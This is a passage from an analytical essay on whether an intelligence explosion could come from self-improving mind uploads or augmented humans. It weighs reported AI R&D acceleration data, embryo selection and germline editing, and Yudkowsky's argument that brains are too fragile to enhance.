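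Ord also points out that equations like this one assume the benefits feed back instantly. Each trip around the loop actually takes time, which he calls the generation time, because engineers have to find an improvement, test it and install it before it can help them find the next. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He discusses a 2025 model by Eth and Davidson in which AI systems keep shortening the training of their successors. All three expect training time to reach a minimum at some point.

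A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but not an explosion in the ordinary sense. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each loop adds the square of the current level. After four loops it has passed three million, even if every loop takes as long as the first. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, the normal result of strong feedback. Hanson's case therefore depends on low returns to research, since a minimum generation time would still allow growth far more abrupt than he expects.

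### What faster thinking can't speed up

Research also includes work that doesn't speed up when the researchers do, such as manufacturing chips or growing cells. This limits the gains from speed just as Amdahl's law limits the gains from extra copies. A project might take 100 weeks, with 90 spent thinking and programming and 10 spent waiting for physical experiments. If uploads speed up only the thinking and programming, the project takes the following times.

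| Speed of the uploads | Thinking | Experiments | Whole project | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 90 weeks | 10 weeks | 100 weeks | none |
| 10 times | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | 19 weeks | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 0.9 weeks | 10 weeks | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.09 weeks | 10 weeks | 10.09 weeks | 9.9 times |

However fast the uploads run, the overall gain cannot exceed tenfold. Running them at 1,000 times human speed instead of 100 costs ten times as much and saves less than six days.

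The researchers would try to reduce the waiting. At a thousand times human speed, ten weeks feels like about 190 years, which is enough time to analyse old data thoroughly and plan the next experiment so that it answers several questions at once. If better planning halved the waiting, the maximum gain would rise to twentyfold. Hanson himself says that fields which depend only moderately on physical processes can spend more money to get around them. So the tenfold limit applies to a project that keeps doing research the way humans do.

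Work on emulation software might need few physical experiments, but it would need a lot of hardware. To find out whether a shortcut in the software leaves an upload sane after ten years, engineers would have to run an upload through ten years of experience. At high speed this takes little calendar time, but it uses as much computing as ten years of work by an uploaded researcher. A project that ran more uploads as researchers would have less hardware left for testing their ideas.

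### How an explosion looks from inside

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines uploads living in a virtual world that someone speeds up evenly by adding computing power. The uploads' thoughts and surroundings would keep pace with each other, so nothing would seem to change unless they looked outside, where everything would appear to slow down. If the extra computing power were used to add inhabitants instead, each one would still be only as intelligent as before. The society might invent things faster, but Hutter sees no clear sign that groups make more intelligent decisions as they get larger.

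He concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If tic-tac-toe were the only activity in the world, for example, perfect play would be easy to learn, and faster computers could never produce a better player.

In Hanson's scenario, the typical upload runs at a thousand times human speed. To that upload, an economy that doubles every month would seem to double about every 83 years. Although the economy would be growing faster than any in history, most of its workers would experience that growth as slower than today's.

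This would be little comfort to outsiders, who would see 83 years of the uploads' work every month. Hutter accepts that they would soon be unable to follow what was happening. His argument is about what should count as an intelligence explosion, and it sets no limit on what a sped-up society could discover. The speed-up is also even only if everything the researchers need is virtual. Once they need a physical factory or laboratory, their surroundings fall behind, and Hutter expects that a mind would then reason more carefully about each decision but have less information to go on.

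### Measurements from AI research

No one can measure how quickly uploads would improve themselves. The closest available evidence comes from AI companies, which now use AI to develop better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that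 figure very uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. If the employees were right and everything else ran at its old pace, a doubling overall would mean that AI had not sped up about 45 percent of the work. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit if the other parts of a programmer's job are a strict bottleneck.

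The gap between 12 and 2 is what Hanson's side would predict. But the pace of progress doubled, and METR found no major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. METR also warned that the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and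 that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

One doubling of the pace is equally consistent with a single large boost and with the start of runaway improvement. Researchers would have to see whether the pace doubles again, and whether the second doubling takes more or less additional effort than the first, to tell which is happening.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code by themselves, can do different kinds of research work. From March to October, the share of tasks they completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The company cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Success also varied widely with the type of work, from 79 percent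 for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Humans still made most decisions about what to work on. The researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described working out ideas in conversation with an agent, and one said the agent had found key insights. OpenAI had warned in September that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that compute could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

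A survey of OpenAI's staff suggests that compute is already scarce. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. They would therefore rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their compute. Compute would probably be even scarcer for a project that could copy its engineers at will, because each copy would need some of it to run.

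OpenAI's rate of progress has risen much less than its use of agents. By October, the average researcher's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work every day, eleven times as much as in May. On OpenAI's version of a general capabilities index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. Both rates appear in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Most of the extra agent work came too recently to have had much effect on models already released, which may be why the return looks small.

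Some of these limits would also apply to uploads. Emulated engineers would need the same computers as their experiments, and a company of them would speed up less than each engineer did. Other limits come from the weaknesses of AI agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still struggle to plan experiments and often produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes. An upload of a senior researcher would have that researcher's judgment from the first day and could do the whole job, not just the parts that suit an agent. This would remove the bottleneck that OpenAI's staff describe most often.

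Uploads compare less favourably on feedback. Successful AI research produces a more capable model, which can then do research its predecessor couldn't. If Hanson is right that brains stay opaque, research on uploads would produce only cheaper or faster copies of the same people. The acceleration at Anthropic includes better tools for researchers, and uploads could match that only by building AI of their own or finding a way to improve the copied minds.

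## The case for making the minds themselves smarter

A million copies of an engineer are no smarter than the original. Some writers therefore want to improve minds directly, so that each better mind can help find the next improvement. One way would be to alter uploads, test them and keep the alterations that help. Another is human intelligence amplification, which works on living people and which parents can already buy in a weak form.

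### Breeding better uploads

Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. An upload project might likewise make emulated minds smarter, even if Hanson is right that nobody can see how those minds think.

Researchers could start with a working upload of a capable person and make many copies, changing each one slightly, perhaps by strengthening one class of synapses or adding neurons to a region. Every copy then works on the same problems. The researchers copy the best performers, alter those copies and repeat the process. Computer scientists call this an evolutionary algorithm. It requires a way to make changes and a way to measure the results, but no theory of how brains produce intelligence.

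Most of the altered copies would be worse than the original, because a brain has many more ways to go wrong than to improve, so the hard part is testing them. Severe damage might be obvious within minutes, but a copy might have to work for years before testers could tell that it was slightly better at research.

Running uploads quickly would shorten the time needed to test changes to them. Suppose uploads run at a thousand times human speed, and the project tests 1,000 altered copies for one day each, as the copies experience it. It then gives the best 50 a year of work and the best five of those another ten years. If it can run 50 copies at once, the three stages take about half an hour, nine hours and three and a half days of outside time. Together they use about 103 years of upload time, which costs roughly $20 million at $200,000 a year for an upload at human speed.

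A standard formula from animal and plant breeding gives the average gain from choosing the top scorer:

gain = i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true ability, and *r* is the correlation between that ability and their test results. The number *i* depends only on how many candidates there are. It is 1.16 for the best of five, 1.54 for the best of ten, 2.25 for the best of 50 and 2.51 for the best of 100.

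Suppose the true abilities of 50 surviving copies have a standard deviation of one IQ point. If the test has a typical error of five points, *r* is about 0.2 and the top scorer is on average only 0.44 points better than the other survivors. If the survivors have lost half a point to their alterations, the top scorer is on average slightly worse than the original. A longer test with an error of one point would raise the gain from selection to 1.6 points. So a project can't save much time by using short tests, except to weed out obvious failures.

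Nobody knows how widely altered uploads would vary in ability (σ), or how often an alteration would help at all. Selection would also favour whatever the test measured, which might be skill at taking tests rather than general intelligence, and it could cause value drift as scores rose.

Improving an upload by selection doesn't require understanding intelligence well enough to build an AI from scratch, just as breeding better wheat didn't require understanding how wheat works. The project could also stop after a modest improvement and ask the smarter uploads to work out how their brains function, which might help them find better changes than chance does.

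### The copies that fail

In the example above, the project creates 1,000 minds each round and rejects nearly all of them. After 100 rounds, or a little over a year, it would have made 100,000 altered people. Each would wake remembering a childhood and a family. Some would be confused, terrified or delusional. Because the copies run so fast, a copy in distress would suffer for almost six weeks if technicians took an hour to notice.

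Experimenting on copies of a scanned person to make them smarter raises a moral objection even if the method works perfectly. The person could consent before the scan, and every copy would remember consenting. But a copy that wakes up damaged may no longer agree, and it is the one who suffers. Relying on volunteers also means the first improved minds would come from people untroubled by creating damaged versions of themselves, and they may not be the most cautious people available.

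A project could reduce the harm by having software pause a copy at the first sign of distress, then storing the copy in the hope of repairing it later instead of deleting it. It could also use animals in early rounds. None of these measures would catch a depression that sets in after five years of apparently normal work, which is the kind of fault the long tests are meant to find.

If uploads have no inner life, the failed copies aren't victims. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion didn't depend on whether uploads are conscious, but anyone deciding whether to make 100,000 altered people has to consider it.

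### Choosing among embryos

Biological selection can use the same formula on embryos, which cannot yet think. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos from the same parents. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points over choosing at random, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that describes their results. This assumes a test that ranks the embryos correctly. Returns diminish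 as the number of embryos grows. Under the same assumptions, the calculated gain from choosing the best of 100 is 18.8 points, only 7.3 more than from choosing the best of ten.

Real scores were much weaker. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the gain at about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, and found that the chosen child's adult IQ would still vary widely. Losses during IVF reduce the gain further, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen calculated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose from ten embryos would gain about 3 points in principle, but he estimated gains of 0.4 and 0.7 points for two groups of real IVF patients.

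Companies now advertise larger gains from embryo selection. Herasight's predictor offers a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In September 2026, its competitor Nucleus Genomics announced a model with a gap of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest scorers in a batch of ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The headline figure was 14 points, but the gain over an average embryo is only half that, or about 7 points.

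The company's arithmetic is at least consistent. It says its score explains 19 percent of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings, which makes *r* about 0.44. If the standard deviation among siblings is 10.6 points, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains 7 points on average, around 60 percent of what Shulman and Bostrom calculated for a perfect test. Even then, nearly a quarter of the chosen children would fall below the average for their own potential siblings.

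The 19 percent figure may not be right. Nucleus tested the score on people of European ancestry, using a short reasoning test to measure intelligence. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that such scores work less well for people of other ancestries and partly reflect social circumstances, which don't help in choosing between siblings because siblings share a home. Comparing siblings avoids much of this problem, and The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that the genetic signal for cognitive traits often shrinks substantially when researchers do so.

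A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus's evidence did not show that the company could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised doctors not to use polygenic screening at all yet, but it is still on sale. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that a full cycle costs between $50,000 and $200,000, and that hundreds of children had been born after such screening as of 2025. The oldest were about five, so nobody has been able to check the predictions against adult intelligence.

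### Many generations in a dish

One round of selection can only choose among the combinations that two parents produce. Shulman and Bostrom described a method that goes further, iterated embryo selection. A laboratory picks the best embryos, takes stem cells from them and turns those cells into sperm and eggs within six months. It then crosses these to make new embryos and repeats the process, and nobody has to be born until the last round. Sparrow (2013) described essentially the same procedure as "in vitro eugenics".

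If every round gained 11.5 points, ten rounds would gain 115 in about five years. The real total would be lower, since selection uses up the variation it works on. The final children would be only distantly related to any one couple. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could make those effects very large.

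Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that give rise to one, so that every cell in the child's body inherits the change. Editing requires knowing which variants cause high intelligence, whereas embryo selection can use any variant that correlates with it. Each cut also risks damage elsewhere in the genome, but the gains don't depend on how many embryos a couple has. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of the technique, says that 300 edits, guided by a million genomes paired with IQ scores, could give someone a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had.

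Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, gives a more cautious calculation in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). Existing scores explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ, *r*, is at least a third. If a laboratory could raise a genome's score by ten standard deviations, predicted intelligence would rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. He thinks one method, selection during the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, might eventually take a few months and cost around $100,000.

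All these figures depend on the assumption that the effects of variants keep adding up far outside the measured range. A contributor to the online discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* calculates that existing human variants would add up to an IQ of about 1,700, and cites chickens that breeders have made 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Another contributor asks whether intelligence is more like running speed, which the body's mechanics limit. The first concedes that an IQ of 1,700 may not be achievable in any meaningful sense, and that even 300 would probably require changes to other traits. A gain of 50 points requires much less extrapolation, though it still goes beyond the data for most families.

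The laboratory work is a more immediate obstacle. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that determine which genes are active, and an embryo develops normally only if it starts with the right marks. Benson-Tilsen calls producing a cell with those marks the main bottleneck. By November 2025, researchers had made working sperm and eggs from stem cells in mice but not in humans, according to *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), an essay sceptical of the whole plan.

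### Changing adults

Augmenting adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen considers delivering gene editors to the brain cells of living people and gives two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, as an optimistic ceiling on the gain. Many cells would never receive the edits, and many of the relevant genes are active only in childhood. Getting the editors into the brain is also an unsolved problem.

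He dismisses existing cognitive drugs as too weak to matter. A more speculative idea is to find the signalling molecules that control how readily a child's brain learns, and give them to adults. That might fail because the brain permanently prunes some of its long-range connections as it matures. A drug could act quickly, but each new one would need years of trials.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from neurons through electrodes and sends signals back. According to *SRG 4*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom doubted that interfaces would do much for healthy people. One reason, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that programmers don't know how to write code that would improve a person's thinking. A participant in the discussion of enhancement remarks that if they did know, the computer could presumably do the thinking without the person.

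Benson-Tilsen is more interested in linking brain tissue to brain tissue. About half the human brain consists of the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, compared with a tenth in rodents, which suggests that such connections matter for intelligence. Wires could add more connections, within one brain or between two people. He guesses that a large effect would take over a million. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people might need roughly a hundredth as many connections, but he isn't sure it would help much with hard problems. Each cycle of improvement would probably take years, because it would mean designing an implant, testing it and operating again.

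### Four days or a generation

The following table compares the routes by the time it takes to get from one improved mind to the next.

| Route | Gain in IQ points | Length of one cycle | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on uploads | unknown | about 4 days in the example above | nobody has an upload |
| Choosing from ten embryos | about 3 to 9 | 20 to 30 years | few embryos, imperfect scores |
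| Germline editing or iterated selection | 50 or more | months to years in the laboratory, then 20 to 30 years | making healthy embryos from stem cells |
| Gene editing in adults | at most 30 to 45 | years | reaching enough brain cells |
| Drugs | small so far | years of trials | no strong candidate |
| Brain interfaces | unknown | years | too few connections, damage to neurons |

With iterated selection, a laboratory could get through ten generations of embryos in five years, which looks faster than the table suggests. But all ten would be selected using a genetic score that scientists had already worked out from people alive today. An intelligence explosion requires the improved minds to improve the method, which they can't do until they have grown up.

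In the 25 years that one augmented child takes to become a researcher, an upload project running a round every two weeks could complete about 650 rounds. It would match a 50-point gain from germline editing if each round gained an average of 0.08 points. Uploading could therefore be the faster route even if each round gained very little, provided the rounds produced some improvement.

Smarter scientists would shorten the laboratory work between generations but not childhood. Suppose it takes 15 years to develop the first strong method, each generation halves the development time for the next, and children need 20 years to grow up. The first four cycles would take 35, 27.5, about 24 and about 22 years, or 108 years in all. Progress would speed up at first, then level off at about one cycle every 20 years. Bodies impose other limits, including the width of the birth canal and the energy a larger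 brain consumes.

Biological augmentation could still change the world. If a whole generation gained 7 points, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem* calculates that if strong germline methods cost $100,000 a child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children. If their average IQ were 150, five million children born each year would exceed 150, more than the roughly 3.5 million people who do today. A society with so many gifted scientists would probably make discoveries much faster than ours, but their numbers would grow over decades, so it would have time to react.

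### Smarter people as a safeguard

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of augmentation, find this slowness acceptable, even reassuring, because they want smarter people to work on alignment, which means building an AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend. They think humans are not yet capable of this. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, written for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Someone a step or two beyond Einstein might notice such mistakes in their own thinking, and might expect an idea to work only when it really would. Humans also start out with human motives, so a modest increase in intelligence shouldn't produce an alien mind.

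Benson-Tilsen sets a more ambitious target of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he answers the worry that some of them would work on dangerous AI. He argues that good outcomes require more understanding than disasters do, so extra intelligence helps people trying to prevent disasters more than it helps those who might cause them, especially when a problem allows only one attempt. He also argues that a world in which brilliant people were already curing diseases would have less reason to take risks with AI, and that smarter AI researchers would see the danger in their own work sooner.

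He also argues, more briefly, that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it should help. The first premise is doubtful, because a world with fewer gifted engineers would presumably take longer to build dangerous AI, and the dispute is over whether that delay would outweigh the loss of safety research. His argument about problems that allow only one attempt is stronger, because an extra million mediocre attempts at such a problem can't replace one good plan.

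*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem* makes two objections. The first is that this approach would take roughly 40 to 50 years: 15 to 30 to develop the technology for large-scale use, at least 20 for the first children to grow up, and some more for them to solve anything. The second is that augmented people might not be safe. Developers can pause an AI, copy it, inspect its reasoning and return it to an earlier state, but they can't do this with a person, and clever people are already known to deceive and seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that carefully selecting altruistic people, enhancing them gradually and designing institutions well should make this risk manageable. Their answer is more convincing for a few dozen researchers slightly smarter than Einstein than for ten million new augmented people a year.

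The two sides hardly disagree on timing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmented researchers would need years or decades, could not win a race against AI companies, and would be useful only if governments first stopped the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky has gone further. In a remark quoted in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he said that even 30 to 50 years of hard work by present-day civilisation wouldn't solve alignment: "You'd need intelligence augmentation first."

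## The case that brains are too fragile to improve

Yudkowsky wants slightly smarter people to work on alignment, but his essay *Growing Up is Hard* (2009) is the best-known argument that pushing a human mind much further would probably break it. He is answering people who say they would like to be a hundred times as smart, as if intelligence were a single quantity that engineers could turn up. He allows that a mind might run as software and keep backups of itself, but he doubts that it could be altered safely.

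### Four premises

Yudkowsky didn't number his steps, but the argument has four premises:

1. Evolution makes brains robust only to the conditions that earlier brains faced, apart from an occasional lucky extra.
2. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are now.
3. A large improvement changes some parts so much that the others no longer work under the conditions they evolved for.
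4. A brain can absorb some changes of this kind, but each one uses up part of its tolerance for the next.

He concludes that a long series of improvements would probably drive a mind mad, or alter what it wants, before making it vastly smarter.

On the first premise, Yudkowsky argues that hominid brains are robust only to the things that went wrong in evolution's billions of trials, so the number of trials does not make them extremely robust in general. A brain survives the loss of a neuron because every ancestor lost neurons, but no ancestor had a frontal cortex twice the normal size, so natural selection never removed the brains that would have coped badly with one.

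Yudkowsky cites psychosis as evidence that the brain tolerates only a narrow range of variation. An ordinary student might suddenly decide that everyone nearby is staring at him because they belong to a conspiracy. The main hypotheses Yudkowsky found were that psychosis comes from too much dopamine in one part of the brain or too little glutamate in another. The imbalance was so slight that years of brain imaging had not identified it. Drugs, tumours and lack of sleep can produce similar symptoms. Yudkowsky reasons that if such small disturbances can derange a normal brain, a deliberate redesign could easily do the same.

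This example is weaker than it looks because it includes only brains that failed and omits any that had an equally large imbalance and stayed well. Psychosis also may not involve unfamiliar conditions. Yudkowsky wondered whether modern diets had made brains easier to upset, though he called this a random hypothesis. A reader replied that people probably went mad in prehistory too. If so, psychosis occurs within the range of conditions that brains evolved for, and it is little evidence of what happens outside that range.

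Yudkowsky supports the second premise with the example of Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and don't show the usual fear of strangers. Many speak early, in complex sentences, yet never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky takes his explanation from Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. The back of the cortex is unusually small in these children, which accounts for their trouble with shapes, while the frontal lobes are close to normal size. Signals from the frontal lobes therefore have more influence than signals from the smaller regions. The child keeps attending to people and words, so social and verbal abilities get most of the practice.

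Yudkowsky warned against inferring that, because humans have a larger frontal cortex than chimpanzees relative to the rest of the brain, enlarging it further would produce something smarter than a human. If Deacon is right, enlarging it would also change which signals dominate the brain. But nobody with Williams syndrome has an enlarged frontal cortex. Even if Deacon is right about the biology, the syndrome is evidence that proportions matter, and it leaves open whether a brain could grow in every region at once.

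The third premise applies more to some methods than to others. Embryo selection uses genetic variants that already occur in healthy people, and the brain grows up with them, so each part can develop to suit the others. A modest gain from embryo selection may therefore stay within the familiar range, but adding neurons to one region of an adult upload would immediately go outside it.

The fourth premise matters most for an intelligence explosion, which requires many improvements in a row. Yudkowsky gives no example of this premise. He asks whether a second change would work as well as the first, whether four would work together, and whether the sixth would show that the brain had no adaptability left.

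The premise could be true if, for example, changes clash with each other. Four changes form 6 pairs, while twenty form 190. Suppose for illustration that each pair has a 1 percent chance of clashing. Four changes would then have a 94 percent chance of avoiding any clash, but twenty would have only a 15 percent chance.

### Minds built for upgrading

Yudkowsky contrasts the brain with a cleanly designed AI made of separate modules, which could upgrade itself a billion times and prove each upgrade correct. A reader objected that no intelligent system can predict everything about its own behaviour, citing limits on what mathematics can prove. Yudkowsky answered that those limits apply to programs in general, and that designers can choose programs they understand. The reader then argued, more convincingly, that proving a new memory module stores facts correctly doesn't prove that the whole AI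 will think better with it.

The AI systems that companies have built don't fit his description either. They are huge trained networks, and nobody can prove what a change to one will do. They have improved enormously anyway, largely because developers can train a larger network from scratch and let its parts adjust to one another. So a system that is hard to understand can still be improved if there is some way to readjust the whole of it after a change. The two sides disagree about whether an upload would allow this.

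*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) argues that people have used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further discoveries, but have never been able to use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. An AI could improve itself in all three ways. If brains are too fragile to alter, an upload could only be made faster.

The same paper contains some evidence against fragility. Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains were growing during this period, and evidently they could still tolerate further changes. But selection had hundreds of thousands of years to readjust everything else as they grew, and an engineer who suddenly enlarges one region has not made those adjustments.

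In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky predicted that it would be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to enlarge a bird or attach jet engines to it. He thought a superintelligent AI with the right goals could improve a brain, by changing one thing while adjusting the five that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. But the people attempting the first upgrade would have only human intelligence. If safe upgrades require a superintelligence, uploads can't create the first one by upgrading themselves.

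### Algernon's Law

An older version of the argument is based on evolution. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The law is named after a mouse in a Daniel Keyes story that becomes brilliant after surgery and then declines. If one mutation could make people much smarter without drawbacks, some ancestor would probably have had it, and it would have spread. Since people don't have such a mutation, any single mutation that would make them much smarter must have drawbacks.

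Yudkowsky was then planning ways around the rule, and its wording allows several. An enhancement might have a drawback that a person would gladly accept, because what helps someone's genes spread doesn't necessarily help that person. Engineers could also design an enhancement that isn't simple, such as a set of changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another. Evolution would need aeons to assemble such a set.

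His own plan accepted this trade-off. Surgeons would place a stimulator in one of a child's emotional centres, so that the brain devoted more neurons to one ability and fewer to others. He expected the resulting specialists to have blind spots, but thought humanity would benefit from people who could solve problems nobody else could.

The 2009 essay predicts that changing the brain will break it, whereas Algernon's Law predicts only that an improvement will have some drawback. A better memory, for example, might require more food. Yudkowsky's view of how the brain fits together also changed between the two works. In 1996 he thought that many mechanisms of human thought had evolved too recently to become tightly interdependent, but by 2009 he held that every part relies on all the others. If he was right in 1996, the second premise describes the ancient systems behind emotion and movement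 better than it describes abstract reasoning, which an upload project would most want to improve.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the rule into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. When nobody can answer it, they advise caution, because the enhancement may have an unnoticed drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version, gives the example of "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

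Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer. One is that trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and 60 percent in newborns. A larger brain would have been a serious burden when food was scarce, and a larger head could have killed mother and child at birth. Rich countries now have plenty of food, and caesarean sections can deliver babies with larger heads.

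Another answer is that evolution favors traits that leave more descendants, but people want other things too. The clearest example is contraception, which lets people turn off their own fertility. Many people are glad to have that ability, and it is easy to see why humans didn't evolve it.

The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't make the improvement. It can't make silicon chips, and it can't plan a route through stages that are worse than the starting point. People might be better off without an appendix, for example, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that evolution can't shrink it away because a smaller one gets infected more easily. Evolution is also slow. By their figures, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand copies of a gene to half of them. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years.

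The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution makes organisms optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that its purpose is to find where evolution falls short. If they overrate evolution, they will raise too many false alarms, but an enhancement that passes such a strict test should inspire more confidence. They add that an enhancement that passes may still fail for some other reason.

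### What the exceptions mean for an upload

An upload's brain doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, and extra neurons would need more computing power instead of more food. If running an upload costs $200,000 a year, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of neurons, an upload with 50% more neurons would cost $300,000 a year. A project would be willing to pay that for a much better researcher. Any enhancement that failed to evolve only because of limits on food or head size therefore passes the challenge.

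Trade-offs inside the brain would remain. Some drugs aim to improve memory by raising levels of acetylcholine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another. The brain could presumably make more of it already but doesn't, perhaps because the extra memories would use up a limited capacity or push out something else. Sleep raises a similar worry because, as Bostrom and Sandberg note, it has poorly understood functions besides saving energy. A faithful emulation would reproduce those functions, so an upload that stopped sleeping might lose them even though it had no need to save energy.

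More improvements are possible because people's goals differ from evolution's. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might trade some of their sense of smell or direction for a better grasp of mathematics, and some awareness of their surroundings for better concentration. An upload in a virtual office would not need to watch for predators. In 1996 Yudkowsky also wanted to remove boredom and burnout, which he thought had evolved to limit the effort people put into work that doesn't help them reproduce.

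An upload project would find it especially attractive to reduce an upload's boredom, but it should be especially careful in doing so. Boredom can lead a researcher to give up on a hopeless idea. Because the edit changes motives directly, it is more likely than adding neurons to cause value drift. It might also serve the goals of the project's owners rather than the upload's.

Most of the limits on what evolution could reach do not apply to software. Engineers could make any number of changes to an upload at once, including ones with no biological equivalent, such as adding a perfect calculator. Finding a package of changes that compensate for one another is harder. With 100 candidate changes, there are about 75 million packages of five. Testing each package for just one day would take about 206,000 years of upload time and cost around $41 billion, and a one-day test would miss most faults.

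Engineers who understood the brain could skip nearly all of those tests. Without that understanding, a project that bred uploads by random alteration would mostly find single changes that help on their own, which evolution was also best at finding. The project could still make progress, because it would be selecting for research ability when food and head size no longer matter.

The evolutionary argument is therefore much weaker against uploads than against changes to living people. The claim that the brain's parts depend on one another isn't weakened in the same way, because it concerns what would happen after a change, whatever the reason evolution never made it. For example, the birth canal explains why people don't have a larger frontal cortex, and it wouldn't limit an upload, but a larger frontal cortex might still drown out signals from the rest of the brain.

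### What backups would catch

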